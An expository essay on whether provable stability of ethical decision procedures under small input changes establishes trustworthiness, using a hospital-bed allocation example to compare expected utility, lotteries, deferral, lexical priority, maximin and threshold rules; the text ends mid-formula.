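# Stability of Ethical Decisions under Small Changes of Input, and What It Shows about Trustworthiness

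## The claim that stable ethical decisions can be proved

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to build systems that weigh moral considerations when choosing what to do. Standard examples include a self-driving car that has to take one of two dangerous routes and a program that ranks patients for scarce treatment. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, treats the lack of a widely accepted ethical theory as a basic obstacle to this work. Some designers therefore look for properties they can require of a system without first settling which moral theory is true.

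A decision is stable if it stays the same, or changes only slightly, when the description of the situation changes a little. Designers can write this as a mathematical condition and, at least in principle, prove that a system meets it. Some offer the proof as a reason to trust the system.

A small invented case shows what is at issue. A hospital has one free bed in intensive care and two patients who need it. A program estimates how much each would benefit, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the hospital's rule gives the bed to the patient with the higher estimate. Patient A scores 0.62 and patient B scores 0.58, so A gets the bed. (These numbers, and all later ones about the hospital, are illustrations.)

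The program and the rule together form a decision procedure, which is any rule, program or model that takes a description of a situation and returns one option or a probability for each option. Its input context is everything it receives, including the wording of the doctor's notes. A perturbation is a change to the input context, such as a nurse rounding A's temperature or writing "short of breath" instead of "dyspnoea". The margin is the gap between the two scores, here 0.04.

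Stability doesn't show that A is the right patient. A decision is correct if the morally relevant facts require or permit it. An engineer can check stability by comparing the procedure's outputs with one another, but checking correctness requires a standard independent of those outputs. If the hospital's database had swapped the two patients' laboratory results, the procedure could consistently give the bed to the wrong person, however the nurse phrased the notes.

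### From circumstances to a choice

*Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (Upreti, Ciupa and Belle, 2025) gives the claim its most explicit mathematical form. Its framework includes a set C of "circumstantial dicta" (c₁, c₂, ...), which are contextual factors such as the state of the road or the condition of a patient. It also includes a set E of "ethical prescripts" (e₁, e₂, ...), which are moral objectives in some order of priority. The self-driving car example has three prescripts: to keep human casualties low, to keep physical damage low, and to interfere as little as possible with the car's present course.

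Probabilities connect the two. P(cᵢ) is the probability that factor cᵢ is relevant in the present case. P(eⱼ|cᵢ) is the weight that objective eⱼ receives when cᵢ holds, so that a high chance of pedestrians on the road raises the weight on pedestrian safety. Each option a also has a utility u(a|cᵢ,eⱼ), a number for how well the option serves objective eⱼ under factor cᵢ. The expected utility of an option adds all of this up:

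U(a) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(cᵢ) · P(eⱼ|cᵢ) · u(a|cᵢ,eⱼ)

The system then picks the option with the largest U(a).

The hospital's figures fit this scheme. Suppose the only objective is to do the most medical good, so its weight is always 1, and the only uncertainty is whether A's infection will respond to drugs. The doctors put the probability of a response at 0.7. A's benefit from the bed is 0.80 if the infection responds and 0.20 if it doesn't. B's benefit is 0.58 either way. A's expected utility is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.62, which is higher than B's, so A gets the bed.

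Upreti and colleagues require the probabilities of the contextual factors to add up to 1, which suits factors that exclude each other. But two of their own medical examples, being in critical condition and having a history of heart disease, can both apply to the same patient. Before anyone could build this, they would have to fix the problem by treating each full combination of circumstances as a single factor, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

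The choice of expected utility is not neutral either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes it as the orthodox response to uncertainty, but also raises cases that fit it badly. For example, if killing an innocent person is always wrong, it is unclear how to assess an act with a minuscule risk of killing one. A proof that expected utility gives stable decisions would not answer such objections.

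### The two stability theorems

Two of the five theorems that Upreti and colleagues list concern stability. Theorem 1, which they call "Ethical Consistency", is about the priorities. Take two contexts, C₁ and C₂, and a similarity measure d(C₁,C₂), a function that gives the distance between them. The contexts count as similar when this distance is no more than a small threshold δ. The theorem then calls for nearly the same weights on the moral objectives in both contexts, and the authors make "nearly" precise with a Lipschitz condition:

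‖P(E|C₁) − P(E|C₂)‖ ≤ L · d(C₁,C₂)

The left side measures how much the two sets of weights differ. L is a fixed positive number called the Lipschitz constant. The inequality caps the change in the output at L times the change in the input.

Suppose a hospital gives weight 0.70 to saving the most life and 0.30 to helping the worst off, and that these weights move to 0.65 and 0.35 when the ward goes from 80 to 82 per cent full. The absolute changes in the weights add up to 0.10, while the input changes by 0.02, so the condition holds only if L is at least 5. If the hospital measured fullness in percentage points instead, an L of 0.05 would be enough for the same behaviour. The value of L therefore means little until someone has chosen the similarity measure.

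Upreti and colleagues describe Theorem 1 as a bound on changes in ethical decisions. But its inequality bounds only the priorities, and a slight shift in priorities can still change a close decision.

Theorem 3, "Robustness Under Uncertainty", deals with the decision itself. Here the probabilities of the contextual factors change, from P(C) to P(C′), perhaps because a new test makes a drug response a little less likely. F(D|C) stands for the decision function, the value that the system attaches to decision D in context C. The theorem reads:

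for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that if |P(C) − P(C′)| < δ, then |F(D|C) − F(D|C′)| < ε

Here ε is the largest change in the outcome that a user is willing to accept, and δ is how small the change in the probabilities must be to stay within it. Upreti and colleagues add that a Lipschitz condition could often supply the proof, this time with a constant K:

|F(D|C) − F(D|C′)| ≤ K · |P(C) − P(C′)|

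The formula subtracts one value of F from another, so F has to be a number, such as a score or the probability of choosing D. A choice between patients A and B is not a number, so one choice cannot be subtracted from another. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that, for the same reason, Lipschitz continuity does not apply to functions with discrete or categorical outputs. When F returns a choice of one option, the property in fact fails at some inputs.

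If F is the expected utility, though, the result is easy to prove when the priorities and utilities are fixed and all utilities lie between 0 and 1. For a given option, let g(cᵢ) be its average utility under factor cᵢ, weighted by the priorities, which also lies between 0 and 1. The change in the option's expected utility is then the sum of the terms (P(cᵢ) − P′(cᵢ)) · g(cᵢ). Its size cannot exceed the sum of the absolute changes in probability, so the bound holds with K = 1. In the hospital example, if the probability of a drug response drops from 0.70 to 0.68, the absolute changes in probability add up to 0.04. A's score falls by 0.012, from 0.620 to 0.608, which is well within the bound.

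Upreti and colleagues describe the contents of their section "Theoretical Foundations and Desired Theorems" as sample theorems and strategies for proving them. They do not present finished proofs. For Theorem 3, they propose a sensitivity analysis that changes P(C) slightly, observes the effect on F, and derives a bound. For Theorem 1, they propose applying a Lipschitz condition to the priorities, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Anyone who builds a particular system would still have to show that its priorities satisfy the condition.

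The same passage links stability to trust, saying that a system with the robustness of Theorem 3 can absorb minor variations while "maintaining trustworthiness across similar but slightly different situations". In addition to stability, the paper calls for a high correlation with human judgments (Theorem 5) and extensive empirical testing.

### Why continuity is not enough

The formula with ε and δ in Theorem 3 expresses continuity, which is weaker than the "proportionately small" changes that the authors describe. Continuity guarantees that some δ exists for each ε, but it does not determine how large that δ is. It could be far smaller than anything a doctor or a sensor can measure.

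The hospital could replace its rule with a weighted lottery in which A's chance of getting the bed rises linearly from 0 to 1 as A's lead over B goes from −0.0005 to +0.0005, and stays constant outside that range. This lottery is continuous, but to keep A's chance from moving by more than 0.05, the hospital would have to know the lead to within 0.00005, and no clinical estimate is that exact.

A Lipschitz constant shows the problem. For this lottery it is 1,000, so an error of 0.01 in the lead could change the probability by up to 10 without violating the guarantee. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing for errors of that size. With a constant of 2, the same error would change A's chance by at most 0.02. A user therefore needs to know how large the constant is relative to the errors that actually occur, and stating only that some constant exists adds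 very little.

Some continuous functions, such as the square root, have no such constant. Raising the input from 0 to 0.0001 raises the output from 0 to 0.01, a hundred times as much, and the ratio grows without limit as the input change shrinks. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) defines the constant as the upper limit of this ratio over all pairs of inputs, and observes that many AI decision-makers either have no finite constant or have one that is hard to find.

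### One patient or all patients

A stability claim also has to specify the inputs for which it holds. Local stability concerns a single input. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls a network locally robust at an input if it returns the same output for every input within a stated distance of that one, and warns that the result depends entirely on how "small" and "perturbation" are defined. The set of altered inputs that a claim covers is its perturbation set.

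Suppose the hospital knows that slips in the notes can move either patient's score by at most 0.01. A then scores at least 0.61 and B at most 0.59, so A gets the bed throughout this perturbation set. This result holds only for A and B, because tomorrow's two patients may have scores 0.001 apart, and the same slips could then change which of them gets the bed.

Global stability would cover every input, which is too much to require of a choice between options. According to *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024), no non-trivial classifier can achieve it, because some inputs always lie close to the point where the verdict changes. The paper therefore restricts the claim to inputs with a large enough margin. The hospital could truthfully claim stability for all pairs of patients more than 0.02 apart, but could make no claim about closer pairs.

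A Lipschitz condition on scores can hold for all inputs, as the proof for expected utility shows, but satisfying it at one point does not prove that it holds everywhere. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a counterexample, a function that returns x when x is rational and 0 when it is not. When the input moves away from zero, the output changes by no more than the input does, but near any other point, arbitrarily small changes of input can make the output jump.

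### Worst case and average

Engineers can also measure stability by the worst case or by the average. Worst-case stability requires that no perturbation in the set changes the decision. Average stability is the probability that the decision survives a perturbation picked at random. If 3 out of 1,000 rewordings of A's file would send the bed to B, the decision has an average stability of 0.997 but is not stable in the worst case. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) notes that the worst-case measure shows only whether the average is below one.

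The average depends on which perturbations are likely, which engineers rarely know, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*. They instead take the lowest average over a set of possible distributions, which gives a figure between the worst case and the ordinary average. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) points out that averages over many cases also shift with the mix of easy and hard examples, so a hospital that seldom faces close decisions will look more stable than one that often does, even if both use the same rule.

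The word "robustness" often covers correctness too. Wang and colleagues describe average robustness as the probability that a prediction stays unchanged, but their formula counts agreement with the true label. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of robustness. "Prediction-change" robustness compares the verdict on the altered file with the verdict on the original. "Corrupted-instance" robustness compares the verdict on the altered file with the right answer for the original, and "error-region" robustness compares it with the right answer for the altered file. Theorems 1 and 3 compare the procedure's verdicts only with each other, which makes the theorems attractive where people dispute the right answer.

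### From a proof to trust

Dargasz's thesis develops a similar idea, moral robustness, which it defines as a guarantee that morally significant changes in behaviour are proportional to morally significant changes in the circumstances. A delivery robot with this property would rescue a drowning person regardless of the colour of the person's coat. The definition depends on a prior moral judgment about which changes are significant, whereas Upreti and colleagues leave that to the similarity measure.

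In either version, the argument from a theorem to a trustworthy machine needs three claims:

- A proof shows that the decisions are stable.
- Stability shows that the procedure is reliable.
- Reliability justifies trust.

A proof applies to a mathematical model, and the model may misdescribe the case. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) acknowledges this limit in a different proposal, where a program compares actions against a ranked list of ethical properties. The paper stresses that such guarantees hold relative to the chosen specification and world model, and do not prove that the ethics are correct. If the model wrongly labels a manipulative message as harmless, the program can reason without error and still select that message. Likewise, a theorem about the hospital's ranking formula does not cover the software that turns a doctor's notes into the number 0.62.

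Stability does not establish reliability, because a rule that always gives the bed to the patient whose surname comes first in the alphabet is stable under every change to the medical notes. Yet some evaluators already attach verdicts to stability scores. *ERTS* (Chaudhari, 2026) describes each option in an ethical dilemma by numbers for features such as harm and fairness, alters those numbers, and records whether a model's choice, confidence and ranking change. It then rates the model "Cleared", "Conditional" or "Failed". For healthcare, clearance requires an overall score of at least 0.85 and no critical failures, among other checks.

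Chaudhari designed the 50 test scenarios to have no obviously correct answer, so the scores cannot measure whether a model chose well. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no failures in 250 tests and scored 0.940, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B had 55 failures and scored 0.737. Chaudhari concedes that Gemini's reasoning may be partly independent of the numbers in its prompt. To that extent, its stability would come from ignoring the information that the test changed. Chaudhari presents the verdicts as tools for internal engineering, with no legal or regulatory force.

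*Black Box Deployed* (2025), which proposes criteria for artificial moral agents, treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for trust. Someone who trusts another party accepts being vulnerable to it, expecting it to act beneficially or at least do no harm. Dargasz likewise asks for consistent willingness as well as reliable competence. Since machines lack motives in the human sense, Dargasz proposes designing the agent so that it is bound by whatever obligations it derives. Patient B's family could accept that the hospital's ranking is always stable and still want to know who decided that it should depend on estimated benefit.

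## Why a choice between options must change abruptly somewhere

Theorem 3 fails at some inputs when the decision is a choice of one option, because a procedure that always picks one option, but picks different options for different inputs, has to switch somewhere. At the switch, even the smallest change of input can change which option is picked. This is true whether or not the choice is about ethics.

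### Closing in on the switch

In the hospital example, let p be the probability that A's infection responds to drugs. A's expected benefit is then 0.20 + 0.60p, while B's stays at 0.58. A gets the bed at p = 0.70, but at p = 0.60 A's expected benefit is 0.56, so B gets the bed.

At the midpoint, p = 0.65, A scores 0.59 and wins, so the verdict must change somewhere between 0.60 and 0.65. At the next midpoint, 0.625, A scores 0.575 and loses, which narrows the range to between 0.625 and 0.65. Each halving leaves an interval with A winning at one end and B at the other. After ten halvings the interval is about 0.0001 wide, and if the halving continues forever, the intervals shrink to a single value, here 0.6333... (0.38 divided by 0.60).

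Patient A gets the bed for some inputs arbitrarily close to the limit, and patient B gets it for others, so the decision is unstable there. A tie-breaking rule doesn't help, because whichever patient wins the tie, the other still wins for some inputs arbitrarily close to the limit.

The argument works for any procedure with at least two verdicts, not just the benefit formula, as long as one can move gradually between inputs with different verdicts through inputs that the procedure accepts. Mathematicians call such a range of inputs connected. With more than two options, the same steps work if one checks at each midpoint only whether A still wins.

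The result may not apply when the range of inputs has gaps. If a laboratory test reports only "sensitive" or "resistant", the hospital can give the bed to A after one report and to B after the other, and no gradual change connects the two reports. Rounding helps less. If doctors record p in whole percentage points, there is no limit point, but A scores 0.578 at 63 per cent and 0.584 at 64 per cent, so the smallest change the records can express still changes who gets the bed.

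### What remains of Theorem 3

To apply this to the theorem of Upreti and colleagues, let the decision function F be 1 if the system picks option D and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a user sets ε at 0.5. Two values of F differ by either 0 or 1, so a difference below 0.5 must be 0. The theorem then requires the system to make the same choice for all probabilities within some distance δ of the original ones.

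That condition can hold everywhere only if the choice never changes, because the possible probabilities form a connected range. Each input is a list of probabilities for the contextual factors, and these add up to 1. Any weighted average of two such lists also adds up to 1, so a straight line of permitted inputs joins any two of them.

A system whose choice never changes would be of little use. If its priorities and utilities were fixed, the same option would have to win no matter which single factor was certain. That option would therefore be best, or tied for best, in every circumstance, so the system would not need to find out which circumstance it was in. Upreti and colleagues want agents to adapt their decisions to the situation, and their rule of picking the option with the highest expected utility does this. In a system that adapts, Theorem 3 can hold for the scores but not for all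 of the choices.

A's score changes only slightly when the decision switches. When p falls from 0.6334 to 0.6333, the score drops by 0.00006, from 0.58004 to 0.57998, and the bed goes to B. By the hospital's own measure, the choice matters very little because the two patients would benefit almost equally, but Patient A still loses the bed.

### Chains of similar cases

A second argument for the same result doesn't use limits or infinitely small changes. Suppose the hospital decides that two cases must get the same verdict whenever their values of p differ by 0.001 or less. A gets the bed at 0.700, so A must also get it at 0.699, and then at 0.698. After a hundred steps, A gets the bed at 0.600, where B would benefit more. If the hospital instead starts by giving B the bed at 0.600, the same policy gives B the bed all the way up to 0.700. The policy therefore requires the same verdict in all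 these cases but doesn't determine which one. A smaller tolerance gives the same result in more steps.

Lawyers use chains like this to persuade judges. When the US Supreme Court ruled for same-sex marriage in 2015, Chief Justice Roberts wrote in dissent that much of the majority's reasoning would apply equally to marriages of three people. Baker and Mezzetti (2020), in *Analogical Persuasion*, built an economic model of when such an argument should persuade a fully rational judge.

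In the model, cases lie on a line from 0 to 1. The case before the court is at 0, where the judge is certain that the activity should be allowed. A "danger case" is at 1, where the judge is certain that it should be forbidden. The position of any other case is the probability that the judge would want to forbid the activity there. A wrong decision carries a penalty, and so does deciding two cases differently. The second penalty is k × (1 − the distance between the cases), so it is highest for identical cases and zero for the two end cases. A judge who has only the end cases to decide therefore decides each on its merits.

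An advocate who wants the activity forbidden therefore brings up a case in between. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 in every case, k is 5, and the advocate's case lies at 0.6. Forbidding all three has an expected cost of 1.4, with 1 for the certain mistake in the first case and 0.4 for a possible mistake in the middle one. Allowing all three costs 1.6, allowing only the first costs 2.4, and allowing the first two costs 3.6. The judge therefore does best to forbid all three, even though the first should clearly be allowed. With these costs, Baker and Mezzetti find that the advocate can succeed with any case between 0.5 and 0.8.

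The result depends on k, which measures how much the judge minds being inconsistent. If k is zero, no analogy persuades the judge. Baker and Mezzetti show that when the advocate can bring as many cases as she likes, her success depends on how much the judge minds making one completely arbitrary distinction. A judge who is willing to make one can break a chain of cases of any length.

### Treating like cases alike

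The chain argument poses a problem for the maxim that justice requires treating like cases alike, which goes back to Aristotle. A familiar complaint is that the maxim gives too little guidance. Schauer argues in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that it is largely a useless tautology without a substantive criterion of likeness. The hospital can't determine from the maxim alone whether two patients with the same expected benefit but different ages are alike.

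In *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) formalise the maxim and show that it is not empty by deriving two substantial principles from it. The first is Aristotle's principle of proportionality, that differences in treatment should match the relevant differences between people. The second is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity, that judges should decide cases as parts of one coherent scheme. But Johnson and Jordan conclude that the maxim settles far more cases than anyone would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable.

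*Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, an earlier unpublished paper (Johnson, 2018), lists metric spaces among its keywords. A metric space is a set with a distance between any two members. If "like" means identical, every rule without a random element satisfies the maxim that like cases should be decided alike. But if it means a short distance apart, the maxim requires the same verdict for every case in a chain where each case is close to the next.

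Proportionality avoids this problem when treatment comes in degrees, such as an amount of compensation, but not when the verdict is yes or no. If two different verdicts count as a distance of 1 apart, a Lipschitz condition requires that verdicts differ by no more than L times the distance between the cases. Any two cases closer than 1/L must then get the same verdict, and so must all the cases in a chain whose steps are each shorter than 1/L.

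If the minimum driving age is 16, the law lets someone who turned 16 today drive but bars someone who turns 16 tomorrow. If the law always had to treat people born a day apart the same way, it could not set any age limit, and would have to either let ten-year-olds drive or bar forty-year-olds.

The cut-off also has measurable effects. *Teenage Driving, Mortality, and Risky Behaviors* (Huh and Reif, 2021) uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below the minimum driving age with people just above it, on the assumption that they are otherwise much the same. It estimates that total mortality in the United States rises by 15 per cent at that age, or 5.84 deaths per 100,000, mostly because deaths in motor vehicles rise by 44 per cent. These figures bear on where the limit should be, but a higher limit would also separate people born a day apart. The advantage of a fixed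 age is that anyone can check it against a birth certificate.

Johnson was harsher in 2018 than in the later article. He called the maxim always either unhelpful or pernicious as a matter of theory, and denied that it gives any moral reason for a particular decision. He left open its use in practice, provided that other values justify it. Designers of ethical decision systems can defend stability in the same way, because it protects patients from clerical slips, without claiming that every pair of similar cases deserves the same verdict.

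### Guaranteeing only the clear cases

Designers can limit the guarantee to inputs far enough from the point where the choice switches, as the hospital does by promising it only for scores more than 0.02 apart. Since B scores 0.58, that promise covers every value of p below 0.60 or above about 0.667.

This is honest and often useful, but it leaves out the close cases, where people most want reassurance. The ranking is already easy to trust when one patient scores 0.90 and the other 0.20. Protecting against larger errors also excludes more cases. If the hospital wants protection against errors of 0.02 in each score instead of 0.01, it can no longer guarantee the ranking of the original pair, because A could fall to 0.60 and B could rise to 0.60, leaving them tied. A proof about a single case has the same limit, because the certified radius, the distance within which the proof guarantees the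 decision, shrinks to zero as the case approaches the point where the decision changes.

### Drawing lots

The hospital's weighted lottery removes the jump, and giving it a gentler slope makes its Lipschitz constant small enough to be informative. Suppose A's chance of getting the bed is 0.5 plus twice A's lead when the lead is between −0.25 and +0.25, 0 below that range, and 1 above it. With a lead of 0.04, A's chance is 0.58. If p drops from 0.70 to 0.68, the lead falls to 0.028 and A's chance falls to 0.556. Theorem 3 holds for this chance at every input.

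The drawback is that B, who would benefit less, gets the bed 42 per cent of the time. A steeper lottery would give B the bed less often but would be less stable. If a lottery has Lipschitz constant L, A's chance of getting the bed can rise from 0 to 1 only over a range of leads at least 1/L wide. With L = 2 that range is 0.5, so B still gets the bed one time in ten even when A leads by 0.20.

Chances that vary smoothly also don't make outcomes vary smoothly. If the hospital faced the same two files on two days and made a new random draw each day, it would choose different patients with probability 2 × 0.58 × 0.42, or about 49 per cent. A fixed rule would have chosen A both times. The hospital could avoid this inconsistency by drawing one random number and reusing it for every case, but that brings back the sudden switch. With the number 0.55, for example, A gets the bed exactly when A's lead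 exceeds 0.025.

Whether the lottery is acceptable depends on what patients are owed. If similar patients are owed similar chances, a lottery can provide them, and some designers of fair classifiers randomise for this reason. But if the bed should go to whoever would benefit most, the lottery will sometimes give it to a patient known to benefit less.

### Passing close cases to a person

The hospital could improve on this by letting the program decide only when the lead is at least 0.02 and sending closer cases to a panel of doctors. If errors such as typing mistakes can change the lead by at most 0.02, none can silently switch the program's decision from patient A to patient B. At worst, an error sends the case to the panel.

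But the program now has three possible answers, "A", "B" and "ask the doctors", so the halving argument applies again. A leads by 0.0202 at p = 0.667, so the program decides, but by only 0.0196 at p = 0.666, so the doctors decide. If the doctors tend to weigh things that the program ignores, this small change in p can determine who gets the bed. The program and the doctors together must still name one patient, and if the doctors follow a consistent rule, their verdicts must switch somewhere too.

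Deferring also takes time. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical decision-maker can guarantee a choice between separate options by a fixed deadline if its input varies continuously. The principle is named after Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

Lamport puts one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1, starts the donkey at x, and writes Aₜ(x) for its position after time t. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. If the laws of physics make Aₜ(x) a continuous function of x, it must also take every value in between. So for any time t, however long, there is a range of starting points from which the donkey has not yet reached either bale, and some of these donkeys starve.

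No mechanism can choose between separate options, always meet a fixed deadline and respond smoothly to its input. The halving argument showed that if a verdict is always ready, it must jump somewhere. Lamport assumes that physical mechanisms never jump, and concludes that for some inputs the verdict won't be ready in time.

His more serious example is a driver who stops at an unguarded railway crossing. The driver crosses safely if he arrives long before the train, and waits if he arrives after it has reached the crossing. If the car's position depends continuously on its time of arrival, some arrival times in between put it on the track when the train comes through. In practice, such a driver might start to cross, hesitate, and switch between brake and accelerator.

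Lamport argues that telling the driver to stop whenever he can't decide, a common suggestion, doesn't solve the problem, because the driver must then decide whether he can decide. The hospital's rule for deferring has the same problem, since someone or something must still settle whether a case is close enough for the panel. Random disturbances don't remove the problem either, because a vibration is as likely to keep a falling ball balanced on a knife edge as to knock a balanced ball off.

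The argument depends on continuity, which Lamport admits no experiment can establish because real measurements have finite precision. Continuity follows mathematically for many systems described by ordinary differential equations. For quantum mechanics, he offers no general argument and only analyzes one device that seems to violate the principle but doesn't. He also doesn't claim to know how often indecision causes accidents at crossings. In practice, the argument implies that a decision may, in rare cases, take much longer than expected.

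This problem hardly matters for the hospital's program. A computer stores each bit as a voltage in one of two ranges with a gap between them, so comparing two stored scores takes a predictable time. The problem arises when a computer reads signals from outside. Lamport reports that engineers deal with it by allowing a little more time, since the probability of still having no answer falls exponentially with time.

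People can also avoid the danger when it is safe to wait. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can brake before choosing a side. He may sit there for a while, but he won't hit the tree. The panel of doctors can likewise take its time if both patients can wait an hour. If one patient will die within ten minutes, the hospital needs a fallback in case the panel hasn't decided by then. If the fallback is to give the bed to the patient with the higher score, the sudden switch at p = 0.6333 returns for every case the panel fails to settle in time.

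## How different ethical rules respond to small changes

Any ethical rule that gives different answers in different cases has a point where the answer switches, but rules differ in how much is at stake there. Under some rules, the two options are almost equally good at that point by the rule's own standard, so picking the wrong one makes little difference. Under others, one option is far better in some respect that matters under the rule, so a rounding error can do serious harm.

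Suppose the hospital considers waiting time as well as medical benefit. The estimated benefits are still 0.62 for A and 0.58 for B, but A has waited 2 hours and B has waited 5.

### Weighted sums

The hospital could combine both considerations in one score:

score = 0.9 × benefit + 0.1 × (hours waited ÷ 10)

A scores 0.578 and B scores 0.572, so A gets the bed. With these weights, an hour of waiting makes up for about 0.011 of benefit, and B overtakes A once B has waited more than 3.6 hours longer than A.

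A defender of the weighted sum wouldn't call that switch a fault, because near it B's longer wait almost exactly makes up for the lower benefit, and the two patients' scores are nearly equal. Errors also do limited damage. If mistakes in the notes move each score by at most 0.005, the true score of the patient who gets the bed is at most 0.01 below the other's.

The weights are harder to defend, because few hospitals could explain why the weight on benefit should be 0.90 rather than 0.88. Yet if the hospital lowers it to 0.88 and raises the weight on waiting to 0.12, B wins by 0.5704 to 0.5696.

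### Strict priority

Under strict priority, waiting time counts only if the benefits are exactly equal. Philosophers call this lexical priority because words in a dictionary are ordered the same way, with the second letter mattering only when the first letters match.

Suppose a rule gives strict priority to benefit and uses waiting time only to break ties. If patients A and B both have an estimated benefit of 0.600 and B has waited 20 hours longer, B gets the bed. If a nurse's rounding raises A's estimate to 0.601, A gets it, even if B has waited a week. Strict priority lets a trivial difference in benefit override a huge difference in waiting time, whereas a weighted sum switches between patients where the two considerations balance.

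Smoothing the scores can't help, because no single score can reproduce strict priority when both quantities vary continuously. Each level of benefit would need its own interval on the number line to fit the different waiting times, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would contain a fraction that no other interval contains, so there could be no more intervals than fractions. But there are more levels of benefit than fractions. Upreti and colleagues' Theorem 3, which holds for expected utility, therefore does not apply here, because there is no score to apply it to.

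Some people will still accept the switch. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gave basic liberties priority over economic gains so that nobody could trade them away. That defence works less well for the hospital bed, because no doctor can estimate benefit to within 0.001. Measurement error would therefore decide who gets the bed in close cases, and waiting time would almost never count.

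### Tolerance bands

The hospital could instead treat any gap in benefit under 0.05 as a tie and let waiting time decide. B then gets the bed, because the gap is 0.04 and B has waited longer. Tiny errors around equality no longer change the decision, but tiny errors around a gap of 0.05 now do. B gets the bed if the gap is 0.049, and A gets it if the gap is 0.051.

The band also creates a problem when there are more than two patients. Suppose C, D and E have benefits of 0.60, 0.56 and 0.52, and have waited 1, 3 and 5 hours. C and D count as tied, so D beats C on waiting time. E beats D for the same reason. But C and E are 0.08 apart, so C beats E on benefit. The preferences are therefore intransitive.

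A program that compares patients two at a time can therefore give the bed to any of the three, depending on which two it compares first. The order of the names in a spreadsheet could decide that. If the program starts with C and D, D wins but then loses to E, who gets the bed. If it starts with D and E, E wins but then loses to C. If it starts with C and E, C wins but then loses to D.

In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), R. Duncan Luce described how differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Someone who can't taste the difference between two cups of coffee with almost the same amount of sugar can still tell one sugar cube from five. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky studied what happens when people ignore small differences on one criterion and decide by a second. He found that some people choose between gambles in circles,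 preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The hospital can break the circle by comparing every patient with the one who has the highest estimated benefit. Only C and D are within 0.05 of the highest estimate, so D gets the bed. But C's estimate now affects the choice between D and E. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.565, E comes within the band and gets the bed instead of D, although nothing about D or E has changed. This result is hard to defend, even for someone who considers the band a sensible allowance for measurement error.

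### Maximin

Maximin judges each option by its worst possible outcome and picks the option whose worst outcome is best:

choose the option a with the largest value of min u(a, s), taken over all possible states s

Maximin gives the bed to B because A's worst outcome, a benefit of 0.20 if the infection doesn't respond to drugs, is below B's certain 0.58. It does this whether the probability of a response is 0.70 or 0.99, so it is far more stable than expected utility under changes in that probability.

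The decision changes only when a possible outcome is ruled out. If a laboratory test rules out a resistant infection, A's worst outcome becomes 0.80 and A gets the bed. If the chance of a resistant infection is instead one in a thousand, the rule still gives up almost 0.22 of expected benefit to avoid it. Whether the program lists an unlikely outcome can therefore matter more than anything else in the file.

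Maximin is easiest to defend where nobody can estimate the probabilities. Small changes in the benefits also change its rating of an option only slightly, since the value of the option's worst outcome can't change by more than the largest change in any of its outcomes.

Rawls applied a similar idea to people instead of possible states, judging social inequalities by their effect on the worst-off group. He raised the objection about small changes himself, noting that it seems extraordinary for the justice of a billion-dollar gain for the better-off to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He replied that the principle applies to the basic institutions of a society, where such cases don't arise, but that reply doesn't cover a program that allocates individual beds.

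### Prohibitions with a threshold

An absolute prohibition forbids an act whatever the consequences. Dargasz mentions the charge that such rules are fanatical because they forbid an act even when it would prevent a catastrophe. Threshold deontology answers the charge by allowing the act when enough is at stake.

Suppose a hospital forbids taking a ventilator from a patient who will die without it, unless doing so would save at least 100 other people in a disaster. If it would save 99, the hospital must let them die. If it would save 100, the hospital may take the ventilator, so adding one person to those at risk can reduce the number of deaths from 99 to 1.

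Larry Alexander pointed out a strange consequence of thresholds in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, someone could make the killing permissible by pulling another person into danger. The killing would then save everyone in danger, including the new person.

How bad the switch is depends on what the threshold means. It could be a very large weight in a weighted sum, so that one killing counts as much as 100 other deaths. The two options are then about equally bad near the switch. But someone who thinks that lives saved cannot justify a killing at all below the threshold has to explain why the hundredth life makes all of them count. A common reply is that the threshold is vague, like the number of grains that make a heap, but a program still has to use a specific number.

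### Uncertainty about the right theory

The hospital may not know which of these rules is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty and represent it by giving each moral theory a credence, or degree of belief, with the credences adding up to 1. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turned several proposals for acting under moral uncertainty into algorithms and tested them in small simulated worlds.

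The simplest proposal is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. With two theories, the verdict flips when the credence in one of them crosses one half, regardless of the stakes. Someone following this rule would choose A if they had a credence of 0.501 in a theory on which A is slightly better and 0.499 in a theory on which A is gravely wrong.

The verdict also depends on how the designers count theories. If utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and a rival has 0.4, utilitarianism wins. If the designers instead list two versions of utilitarianism with 0.3 each, the rival wins, even if both versions recommend the same patient. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest merging theories whose values are comparable before dealing with the others, which would remove this problem.

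Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes the stakes into account. Choiceworthiness, W, is a number for how strongly a theory favours an option, and C is the credence in that theory:

EC(a) = Σᵢ Cᵢ · Wᵢ(a)

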